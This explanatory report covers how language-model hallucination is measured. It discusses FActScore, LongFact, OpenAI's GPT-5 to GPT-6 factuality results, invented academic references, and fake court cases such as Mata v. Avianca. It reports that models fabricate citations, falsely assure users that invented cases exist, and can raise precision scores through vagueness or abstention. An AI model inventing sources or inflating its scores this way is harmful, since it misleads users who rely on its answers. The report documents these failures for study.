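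### Results for three systems in 2023

Reviewers checked biographies of 183 people written by OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT and by PerplexityAI, which searched the web. The table's last three columns give shares of the claims in each system's biographies, and the "supported" column is the FActScore.

| System | Prompts answered | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
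| InstructGPT | 99.5% | 26 | 42.5% | 43% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 85.8% | 35 | 58.3% | 32% | 10% |
| PerplexityAI | 90.7% | 41 | 71.5% | 12% | 16% |

Irrelevant claims count against a system. They include claims that depend on an earlier unsupported one, such as the prize for Brandl's textbook.

PerplexityAI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. More than half of its shortfall came from irrelevant claims, many of them copied from search results. It also got facts wrong. For example, it called the baseball player Eric Hacker his league's Pitcher of the Year, when according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. Its citations didn't help readers spot such errors, because it attached them to supported sentences (36.0%) about as often as to unsupported ones (37.6%).

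ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became rarer in pretraining text. PerplexityAI searches the web, but its score still fell by half.

All three systems were less accurate towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that early claims, such as nationality and profession, are more common in the training text, and that one mistake can lead to others. Short-answer tests can't detect this second effect.

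Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues wrote programs that retrieve Wikipedia passages for each claim and ask a language model whether the claim is true. For each of the three systems, the best program came within 2 points of the human score, but no single program did so for all of them. One that used Meta's LLaMA was off by 0.4 points for ChatGPT and 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. A program can also misjudge many claims and still produce an accurate average if the false claims it accepts offset the true claims it rejects.

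FActScore then used the programs to score 12 models on biographies of 500 more people. GPT-4 scored about the same as ChatGPT on precision, but it declined fewer prompts and wrote 61 claims per biography instead of 37, so it made far more true claims and far more false ones.

### Why precision rewards short and vague answers

A model can raise its FActScore without knowing more. If Brandl's biography stopped after its first sentence, its score would rise from 70% to 100%. Writing "studied at university" instead of "studied in Vienna" would turn an unsupported claim into a supported one. A model can also raise its average by declining to write about obscure people, because FActScore leaves out declined prompts.

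Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside FActScore. Two of the open models they tested, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, scored about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography and Vicuna made 46.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers about particular objects, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. To score the answers, they built SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in which a language model checks claims with Google searches. They also proposed a score that gives credit for the number of correct claims. If an answer has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, and a user wants $K$ facts, then

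$$P=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}.$$

$P$ is precision and $R_K$ is recall, which stops rising once the answer has $K$ supported claims. If $S$ is zero, the score is zero. For a user who wants ten facts ($K = 10$), Brandl's full biography scores 0.70 and the one-sentence version 0.67. For a user who wants five ($K = 5$), the one-sentence version scores higher, at 1 compared with 0.82. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on $K$.

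Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but that GPT-4 Turbo had a much higher $F_1@64$, 95.0 compared with Haiku's 73.5. Based on the published scores, Haiku gave an estimated 39 supported claims per answer and GPT-4 Turbo an estimated 93, although their precision differed by less than 3 points.

This kind of recall only counts claims, so it doesn't detect important omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that explains how she was excluded from the succession but not how she returned to it and became queen. A model could make up for such an omission in $F_1@K$ by adding minor facts.

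The test conditions also affect the score. SAFE adds a request for as many details and examples as possible, which may push a model into subjects it knows less well. *FactAlign* (2024) checked claims against Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts of supported claims per answer correlated with SAFE's at 0.93, and its counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. The choice of source seems to matter more for counting unsupported claims than for counting supported ones.

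### How often a long answer contains an error

A low error rate per claim can still leave many answers with at least one error. If each of $n$ claims is wrong with probability $e$, and the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

| Claims in the answer | Answers with an error, 1% of claims wrong | Answers with an error, 5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
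| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% |

To keep 95% of 30-claim answers free of errors, a model could get only about one claim in 600 wrong.

Errors in real answers aren't independent. They probably cluster, since ChatGPT was much less accurate about rare people. If 1% of claims are wrong and each answer makes 30 claims, the share of answers with an error could be anywhere from 1%, if those answers are wrong throughout, to 30%, if no answer has more than one error. Readers can't calculate this share from the claim-level error rate alone, so developers need to publish both.

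### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI published both rates when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It ran the models with web browsing on, using prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, and used a grading model with web access to find major and minor errors. The table shows the results from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The model gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking replaced o3.

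| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both new models gave slightly fewer correct claims per response, but shorter answers explain little of gpt-5-thinking's improvement. The figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per response, 1.1 of them wrong, and that gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5, 0.3 of them wrong. Total claims fell by about 15%, while wrong claims fell by about 70%.

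People who checked the grader's claims independently agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch real errors that people missed. Still, disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large compared with error rates of 5% to 13%. The differences between models are more reliable than the rates themselves, as long as the grader applies the same standard to all the models.

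OpenAI also ran prompts from LongFact and FActScore with a different grading procedure. Its o3 model listed the relevant claims in each response, then checked them on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. The table gives the share of wrong claims on LongFact's questions about objects and on FActScore's biographies. The figures come from OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. OpenAI tested GPT-4o and gpt-5-main only with browsing off.

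| Model | LongFact objects, browsing on | LongFact objects, browsing off | Biographies, browsing on | Biographies, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | 1.1% | – | 5.6% |
| gpt-5-main | – | 1.3% | – | 6.9% |
| o3 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 24.2% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.1% | 9.6% | 5.1% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

These biography results aren't comparable with the 2023 FActScores. Min and colleagues counted a claim against the model if Wikipedia didn't support it, whereas o3 could count it as correct if any web page did. Irrelevant claims also lowered the 2023 scores, but OpenAI's procedure left them out.

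Browsing helped most with biographies, where gpt-5-thinking made almost four times as many errors without it. But both GPT-5 reasoning models were far more accurate than their predecessors, with or without browsing.

With browsing off, GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the six models on LongFact objects, and gpt-5-main did slightly worse than GPT-4o on both tests but better on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same error rate on those prompts, but on biographies without browsing, o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's. On SimpleQA, o3 had made fewer errors than GPT-4o.

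These reversals may come partly from differences in how much the models write. If o3 gives more detail about obscure people, or declines less often, its error rate will be higher even if it knows as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI's charts for LongFact and the biographies don't include the number of claims or the abstention rate, so they don't show whether this happened.

In an outside test of literature reviews, the researcher Akari Asai found that without internet access, GPT-5 invented or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o, according to Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less Than Previous Models Do*, a repost from *Nature*. GPT-5 still got 39% of its citations wrong, a far higher error rate than OpenAI reported for claims on LongFact.

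### GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) again used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. The first two columns of figures below are OpenAI's results, apparently with browsing on, as reported by the news site Aigazine. The last column comes from stephenvantran's blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), which relays figures that the news site Mashable took from OpenAI. These seem to be for browsing off, and they are probably shares of responses, because they are much higher than the claim-level rates.

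| Model (reasoning version) | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error | Hallucination rate, browsing off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

If this reading is right, GPT-5.1 was less accurate than GPT-5 when both could browse and more accurate when neither could. It may have had better knowledge but made worse use of what it found on the web, though differences this small could also come from the grader.

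GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate in all three columns. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* advertised that, with search and maximum reasoning effort, responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1. In the system card, OpenAI more cautiously described GPT-5.2 as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. It also reported that, with browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

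GPT-5's results show why the August and December figures can't be compared directly. Its claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while the share of its responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Improvements to the model alone should have lowered both rates, and harder prompts alone should have raised both. OpenAI probably changed how it identified or counted claims. For example, a grader that splits answers into more small, easy claims would lower the claim-level rate without making any response more accurate.

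Errors fell by 27% from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 within the December test. Comparing gpt-5-thinking's 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would instead give a reduction of 82%.

### Conversations that users had flagged

For GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI switched to testing on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. These are much harder than typical conversations, and they include only errors that someone noticed. Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions, so this test may miss some of the most convincing falsehoods.

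OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained an error only 3% less often. The first figure is ambiguous because a model that is right more than 81% of the time can't become 23% more likely to be right. Either GPT-5.4 got at least 19% of its claims wrong on these prompts, or OpenAI meant that 23% fewer claims were wrong.

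OpenAI explains the gap between the two figures by the larger number of claims in GPT-5.5's responses. Suppose that GPT-5.4 made ten claims per response and got 10% of them wrong. If errors were independent, 65% of its responses would contain at least one wrong claim. If GPT-5.5 got 7.7% of its claims wrong, it would have to make about 12.5 per response for that share to fall by only 3% in relative terms, to 63%. Each response would then contain about one wrong claim with either model, but about 2.5 more correct ones with GPT-5.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the reader wants more information or an answer without errors.

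OpenAI changed the measures again with GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It reported whether a response contained any error and whether it repeated the error the user had flagged, but no longer gave a claim-level rate. The largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged ones significantly less often.

The second measure is less sensitive to length because it concerns one known mistake. However, a model can avoid repeating that mistake by omitting the subject or by making a different mistake. Even the model that made the original mistake wouldn't repeat it every time, so part of an apparent improvement could be chance.

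Shorter answers may explain some of Sol's advantage on the first measure. On HealthBench, a test of health conversations, its responses averaged 1,764 characters, compared with 2,313 for GPT-5.5. If Sol was also briefer in the flagged conversations, it had fewer opportunities to make a mistake, and its claims may have been no more accurate than GPT-5.5's.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. Its HealthBench answers averaged 1,760 characters, almost exactly as long as Sol's, so brevity is less likely to explain the improvement this time. The result also fits AA-Omniscience, where Astra guessed far less often than Sol.

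OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, so these rates can't be used to extend the series from 2025. It also found that Astra's improvement was especially large at very low reasoning effort. Someone who already runs these models at high effort should therefore expect a smaller gain from upgrading.

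## Invented academic references

A model can invent the sources it cites, so citations don't always make a long answer easier to check. References are unusually easy to invent because they follow a few fixed patterns of author, year, title, journal and pages. A model learns these patterns from a huge number of examples, but any particular reference may appear only a few times in its training text. The model also learns which surnames, title words and journals go with each subject, so almost any combination of them looks plausible.

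In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) asked Google's chatbot Bard for clinical trials on shoulder problems. In one reply, four of the five titles began "Tranexamic acid for the prevention of bleeding in arthroscopic". The articles don't exist, though Bard placed them in *Arthroscopy*, a real journal.

Kalai and Vempala saw no statistical reason for models to invent references, because most publications appear many times in the training text. This reasoning applies best to famous works. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, which invented between 14% and 95% of their citations. The models cited well-known titles repeatedly across runs and were more likely to invent less prominent works. They invented 28% of the works they dated 2000 and 99% of those they dated 2025. Papers from 2025 have had little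 time to be cited, and a model may never have seen them.

### Three ways a citation can fail

The cited work may not exist, or it may exist but be cited with the wrong authors, year, volume or other details. Even when the citation is accurate, the work may not support the claim.

A catalogue search usually exposes the first two failures, but finding the third requires reading the source. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", citing Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and the citation is correct, but SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that wouldn't change over time.

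Researchers differ on when a reference with wrong details counts as invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing-education papers, counted a reference as hallucinated because its authors were entirely wrong, though all were prominent in the field and the title and venue were correct. Chelli and colleagues required two errors among the title, first author and year to call a reference hallucinated, so they would have counted this one as real if the year was right.

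### GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews in April 2023 on 42 topics typical of first-year university essays, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the UK economy. The prompt asked for about 2,000 words and at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for each cited work in library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites, and counted it as real if they found a close match for both title and authors.

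| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Invented, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Invented, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Invented, books | 23% | 8% |
| Invented, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works with a substantive error in the citation | 43% | 24% |

This is a large improvement, and the two models had identical prompts. But GPT-4 also cited almost twice as many works, so the average number of invented references per review fell less sharply, from about 2.9 to 1.8. Only 2% of the invented articles were attributed to invented journals, so a reader who recognised the journal would have learned almost nothing about whether the article existed.

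Chelli and colleagues set a harder task in July 2023. They took 11 published systematic reviews of trials on the shoulder's rotator cuff and asked each chatbot to find trials that met each review's criteria. GPT-3.5 invented 40% of its 139 references, GPT-4 29% of its 119, and Bard 91% of its 104. The difference between the two GPT models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so this study is weaker evidence of progress than Walters and Wilder's.

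Real references weren't necessarily useful either. GPT-4 found only about 14% of the trials in the original reviews, and although the prompt asked for randomised trials, about half of the real papers it listed were other kinds of paper.

For *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (2025), Linardon, Jarman and colleagues asked GPT-4o in June 2025 to write six literature reviews on mental health, each with at least 20 citations. For each of three disorders, they requested a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments. GPT-4o invented 35 of its 176 references, or 20%.

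The rate of invented references was 6% for major depression, 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder, which has attracted much less research. This fits the idea that models invent more when they have less training text on a topic. But there was only one review for each combination of disorder and review type, and two of the six reviews contained 21 of the 35 invented references. Specialised prompts raised the rate for binge eating disorder from 17% to 46%, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate.

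Another 64 of GPT-4o's references pointed to real works but had errors, most often in the DOI, the permanent identifier that links to an article. Altogether, 56% of the references were invented or wrong in some detail. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article, so a working link is weak evidence that a reference is genuine.

### Why these rates don't form a trend

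GPT-4 invented 18% of its references in one study, and GPT-4o invented 20% in another two years later. OpenAI may still have made progress, because the choice of task and definition can matter more than the difference between the two models. In tests three months apart, GPT-4's rate was 18% on student essay topics and 29% on shoulder trials. GPT-4o also had to supply at least 20 references per review instead of five, some of them on narrow subjects, and was told to favor recent work.

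Web access can matter even more. Without it, GPT-5 invented or garbled 39% of its citations in Akari Asai's test of literature reviews. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports that the ordinary user-facing version invented only 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic guidelines, although fewer than half were correct in every detail. An earlier study found that GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, invented 7.9% of its references on a related guideline. The prompts, guidelines and browsing conditions differed, so we can't tell from these two results whether GPT-5 invents fewer references.

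These studies also required the models to cite something. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) points out that researchers hadn't first established whether models offer citations without being asked. A fixed minimum number of references may push a model to invent the last few, so a user who doesn't set a minimum might see a lower rate of invented references.

Invented references still appear in current products. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* reports that every chatbot in the comparison returned some, except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool that may search existing literature instead of relying on the model's memory.

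### HalluHard

Checking only whether a work exists misses the third kind of failure. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test both whether sources exist and whether they support the claims. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medical guidelines and programming. In one legal question, a man is on trial for assault, and the model must say whether a witness may testify that the defendant said the night before that he was going to visit his mother in a distant city.

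Fan and colleagues based the research questions on papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers had 5 to 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, for three turns in all. Every question outside programming comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text.

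The marking then proceeds in four steps:

1. A program extracts individual claims that have a citation. Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each subject and up to five claims from each response, for a maximum of 1,500 claims.
2. A language model searches the web for the source. It decides when it has enough evidence and can search up to five times.
3. The program downloads web pages and PDFs and selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
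4. A language model decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source fully supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

Programming answers seldom cite sources, so the marking model checks for software packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist. One such error fails the whole response. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed (for programming, the percentage of responses), rounded to the nearest whole number. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and the standard GPT-5 ran with little or no reasoning.

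| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 97 | 95 | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-5 mini | 64 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 53 | 91 | 93 | 50 | 72 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 47 | 87 | 84 | 41 | 65 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 34 | 75 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 36 | 53 | 49 | 16 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 93 | 96 | 63 | 80 |
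| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 87 | 86 | 37 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45 | 84 | 86 | 26 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 33 | 30 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 84 | 86 | 32 | 62 |

These rates are much higher than the 1.4% that gpt-5-thinking scored without browsing on LongFact's questions about objects. HalluHard's questions are harder. Its standard is also stricter, because even a true statement fails if the cited source doesn't support it.

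Larger models did better within both the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 families, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5. Web search greatly reduced failures in research and medicine, but with it GPT-5.2's failure rate rose slightly in law and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by about 3 points in programming.

Switching reasoning on usually helped, though DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one. Raising the reasoning effort had less consistent effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% from low to high effort, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. Fan and colleagues suggest that longer and more detailed answers create more chances for error. That explains a larger number of errors, but the failure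 rate would rise only if the added claims were less reliable than the rest.

Failure rates rose in later turns in every subject except programming. A model's earlier answers stay in its context, and it sometimes repeats an incorrect reference from them. On the research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Repetition probably can't explain the whole increase, especially for Claude. The follow-up questions may also have been more specific and so harder to answer from memory. Programming conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities for mistakes.

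### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues report that unsupported content is far more common than faulty references. The two rates overlap because a claim automatically counts as unsupported under the marking instructions if its reference fails. Subtracting the rate of faulty references from the rate of unsupported claims gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The table does this for the research questions, with all figures as percentages of claims.

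| Model | Faulty reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1 | 45.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and web search | 6.4 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.3 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 |

For GPT-5.2, web search removed most of the faulty references but hardly changed the share of claims that misused a correct reference. A reader who only looked up each reference would have caught 38% of the model's failures without web search and 12% with it. The remaining failures are harder to notice because the source exists.

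Models cite nonexistent works even less often than the first column shows, because the marking model also rejects real works cited with small errors. It rejected one reference for giving an article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

A likely reason for the pattern is that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Web search gives the model the title and a link, but Fan and colleagues note that models couldn't directly open PDFs from the links they retrieved. Claude also cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, so some of Claude's advantage may come from choosing sources it could read.

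The strict marking inflates the content failures because a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. In one example, a response cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for the advice that teachers should guide struggling students with questions instead of solving problems for them. The marking model failed the claim because it found the general idea in the book but not the sample physics questions. Human annotators disagreed. Across about 120 research claims, the marking model agreed with people on 97% of references but only 88% of content judgments, while two people agreed with each other 93% of the time on both measures. Errors of that size don't undermine the main finding, but they make differences of a few points between models unreliable.

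Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions were about invented works of art and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones. Models tended to decline the questions about invented works and guess at those about obscure works. As with GPT-4o and Hackergame, models seem to answer when they know a little about a subject, even if they don't know enough to answer correctly.

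### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references have passed peer review. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing, and found that nearly 300 contained at least one reference to a work that doesn't exist. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025, and more than 100 of them were in its main proceedings or Findings, its second tier.

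GPTZero, a company, found more than 100 invented citations in papers published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026). Its checking tool wasn't publicly available to authors or reviewers at the time. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes Ansari's separate analysis of 100 such citations in 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Two-thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 had several wrong details. A person who mistypes a year usually gets the rest of the reference right, so multiple errors point more strongly to a language model.

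The share of bad references is still small. *GhostCite* checked about 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Its program flagged 2,530 citations, or about one in 870, because it found no sufficiently similar title. Some of these may not be invented, since a badly transcribed title can look the same as a fake one. The method can also miss fakes, since a reference with a real title and the wrong authors would pass.

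Manual checks can greatly shrink lists of suspicious references. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers. The checks were deliberately conservative, so some of the others may also be invented. All the confirmed cases were in the most recent papers. At SIGCSE TS, a computing-education conference, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. A few careless authors can have a large effect on numbers this small, and one paper at another conference contained seven hallucinated references.

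*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers many more fields, using papers from the preprint sites arXiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles. Submissions that arXiv's moderators rejected had higher rates of nonexistent references, but many such references still got through moderation, and some reached journals.

### Why the counts can rise while models improve

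The number of invented references in print depends on how many references authors take from models, what share of those don't exist, and what share of the invented ones authors and reviewers catch. If authors take 10,000 references from models in one year, 20% don't exist, and authors and reviewers catch 90% of those, 200 reach print. If the next year's models invent only 8% but authors take 40,000 references from them, 320 reach print at the same catch rate.

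The evidence fits growth in use. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* found more nonexistent references in the arXiv fields where authors seemed to rely more on language models (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. The published counts can't show whether the models themselves are improving at citation, because nobody knows how many references came from each model. Authors also don't all use the best model. In August 2023, GPT-3.5 was free while GPT-4 cost $20 a month, so many users probably had GPT-3.5, which invented references at three times the rate of GPT-4.

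Checking citations could offset the growth in use, but asking another chatbot to check them is a poor substitute for looking up the work. The models in *GhostCite* were right only 38% of the time on average at judging whether citations were valid, which is worse than guessing. Even search engines can mislead authors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* also tracked nonexistent works that already appear in Google Scholar as references, so an author who finds one there may conclude that it is real.

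## Invented court cases in legal answers and filings

Language models can invent the court decisions that lawyers cite to support their arguments. The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*. According to the court's *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline because a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their reply. They cited at least six decisions that don't exist, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and quoted from them.

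The court couldn't find the cases the lawyers had cited and ordered them to supply copies. According to *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* on Kris Yotam's wiki, ChatGPT had told the lawyers that the cases "indeed exist" and were in LexisNexis and Westlaw, the two main US legal databases. The lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written, which contained more invented citations. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to every judge whom the fake opinions named as an author.

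ChatGPT's assurance that a case was real was almost worthless as evidence. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four models whether particular court cases existed. GPT-3.5 wrongly denied that a real case existed at most 3% of the time, partly because the models tended to answer yes about any case, including fake ones.

### What four models knew about US case law

Dahl and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases each from the US Supreme Court, the federal appeals courts and the federal district courts, where most federal cases begin. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 more than 200,000 questions each. The questions covered 14 tasks, the easiest of which was confirming that a case exists. Others included naming the court that decided a case, stating its central holding (the legal rule it established) and judging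 whether two cases agree.

Answers to nine of the tasks could be checked against existing records. On these tasks, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The table shows some of GPT-4's results. All rows except the last come from prompts that included three solved examples.

| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
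| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | – |
| Which earlier case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is its central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all the tasks and models, error rates were lowest for the Supreme Court and highest for the district courts. Among Supreme Court cases, they fell sharply for the most prominent tenth. This fits the pattern in other subjects, where models recall well-known facts and guess at obscure ones. But the question about which court decided a case exaggerates the difference between courts, because the prompt included a citation that revealed the level of court, leaving one possible answer for Supreme Court cases and 94 for district court cases.

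GPT-4 did little better than chance at telling whether a court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. It did no better at judging whether two cases agreed. In that test, it was wrong on 45% of the 5,000 pairs. A program that always answered "agree" would have been wrong on 43%, because 2,839 of the pairs agreed.

The researchers had no answer key for central holdings and four other complex tasks, so they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions between the two answers. They call the share of contradictory pairs a lower bound on the hallucination rate, because two answers can agree and both be wrong. But a contradiction proves only that at least one of the two answers is false. GPT-4 contradicted itself in 60% of pairs about Supreme Court holdings, which guarantees only that at least 30% of its answers were false, although the true figure is probably higher. Each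 of these rates comes from just 100 cases.

### Abstention, false premises and calibration

Dahl and colleagues counted abstentions as non-hallucinations, which greatly affected the results of at least one task. When they asked for a quotation from an appeals-court case without giving examples, the hallucination rate was 0% for GPT-3.5 and 0.1% for GPT-4. With three examples in the prompt, the rates were 100% and 64%. The models almost certainly declined to answer until the examples led them to, because they can't have known exact quotations from thousands of appeals-court cases and then forgotten them. More abstentions may also explain why GPT-4's error rate for citations was lowest in the district courts, although Dahl and colleagues report that abstentions were generally rare.

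People without legal training may also ask questions that rest on a mistake. To test how models handle such questions, the researchers asked about dissenting opinions that judges never wrote and about the year the Supreme Court overruled cases that it had never overruled. For Supreme Court cases, GPT-4 accepted the false dissent 69% of the time, compared with 34% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 accepted false overrulings less often than GPT-3.5 did, at 53% compared with 82%. Llama 2 almost never accepted either premise, but it often rejected the dissent by claiming that the judge or the case didn't exist.

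To measure calibration, Dahl and colleagues sampled ten more answers to each question and used the share that matched the model's main answer as its confidence. All four models were overconfident. PaLM 2 had the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.057, followed by GPT-3.5 at 0.099, GPT-4 at 0.190 and Llama 2 at 0.421.

GPT-4 was the most accurate model but only the third best calibrated. When asked to name the author of a Supreme Court opinion, with no examples in the prompt, it was right about 20% of the time and had an expected calibration error of 0.443, which implies an average confidence of about 64%. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's hallucinations are more likely to mislead users than those of GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2.

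PaLM 2 got practically every appeals-court citation wrong, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) on that task was just 0.004. Its sampled answers almost never matched its main answer, so its measured confidence was about as low as its accuracy. A lawyer who asked only once wouldn't see that disagreement.

### Research tools that search a legal database

Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. The software searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool, Lexis+ AI.

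Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before running the main test, so they couldn't pick out the ones that the tools got wrong. The set had four parts:

- 80 general research questions, some from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions where the answer depends on the place or on recent changes in the law
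- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, including one about a pedestrian charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels

Lawyers and legal researchers then marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. A separate marker checked 48 answers and agreed with the original marks 85% of the time.

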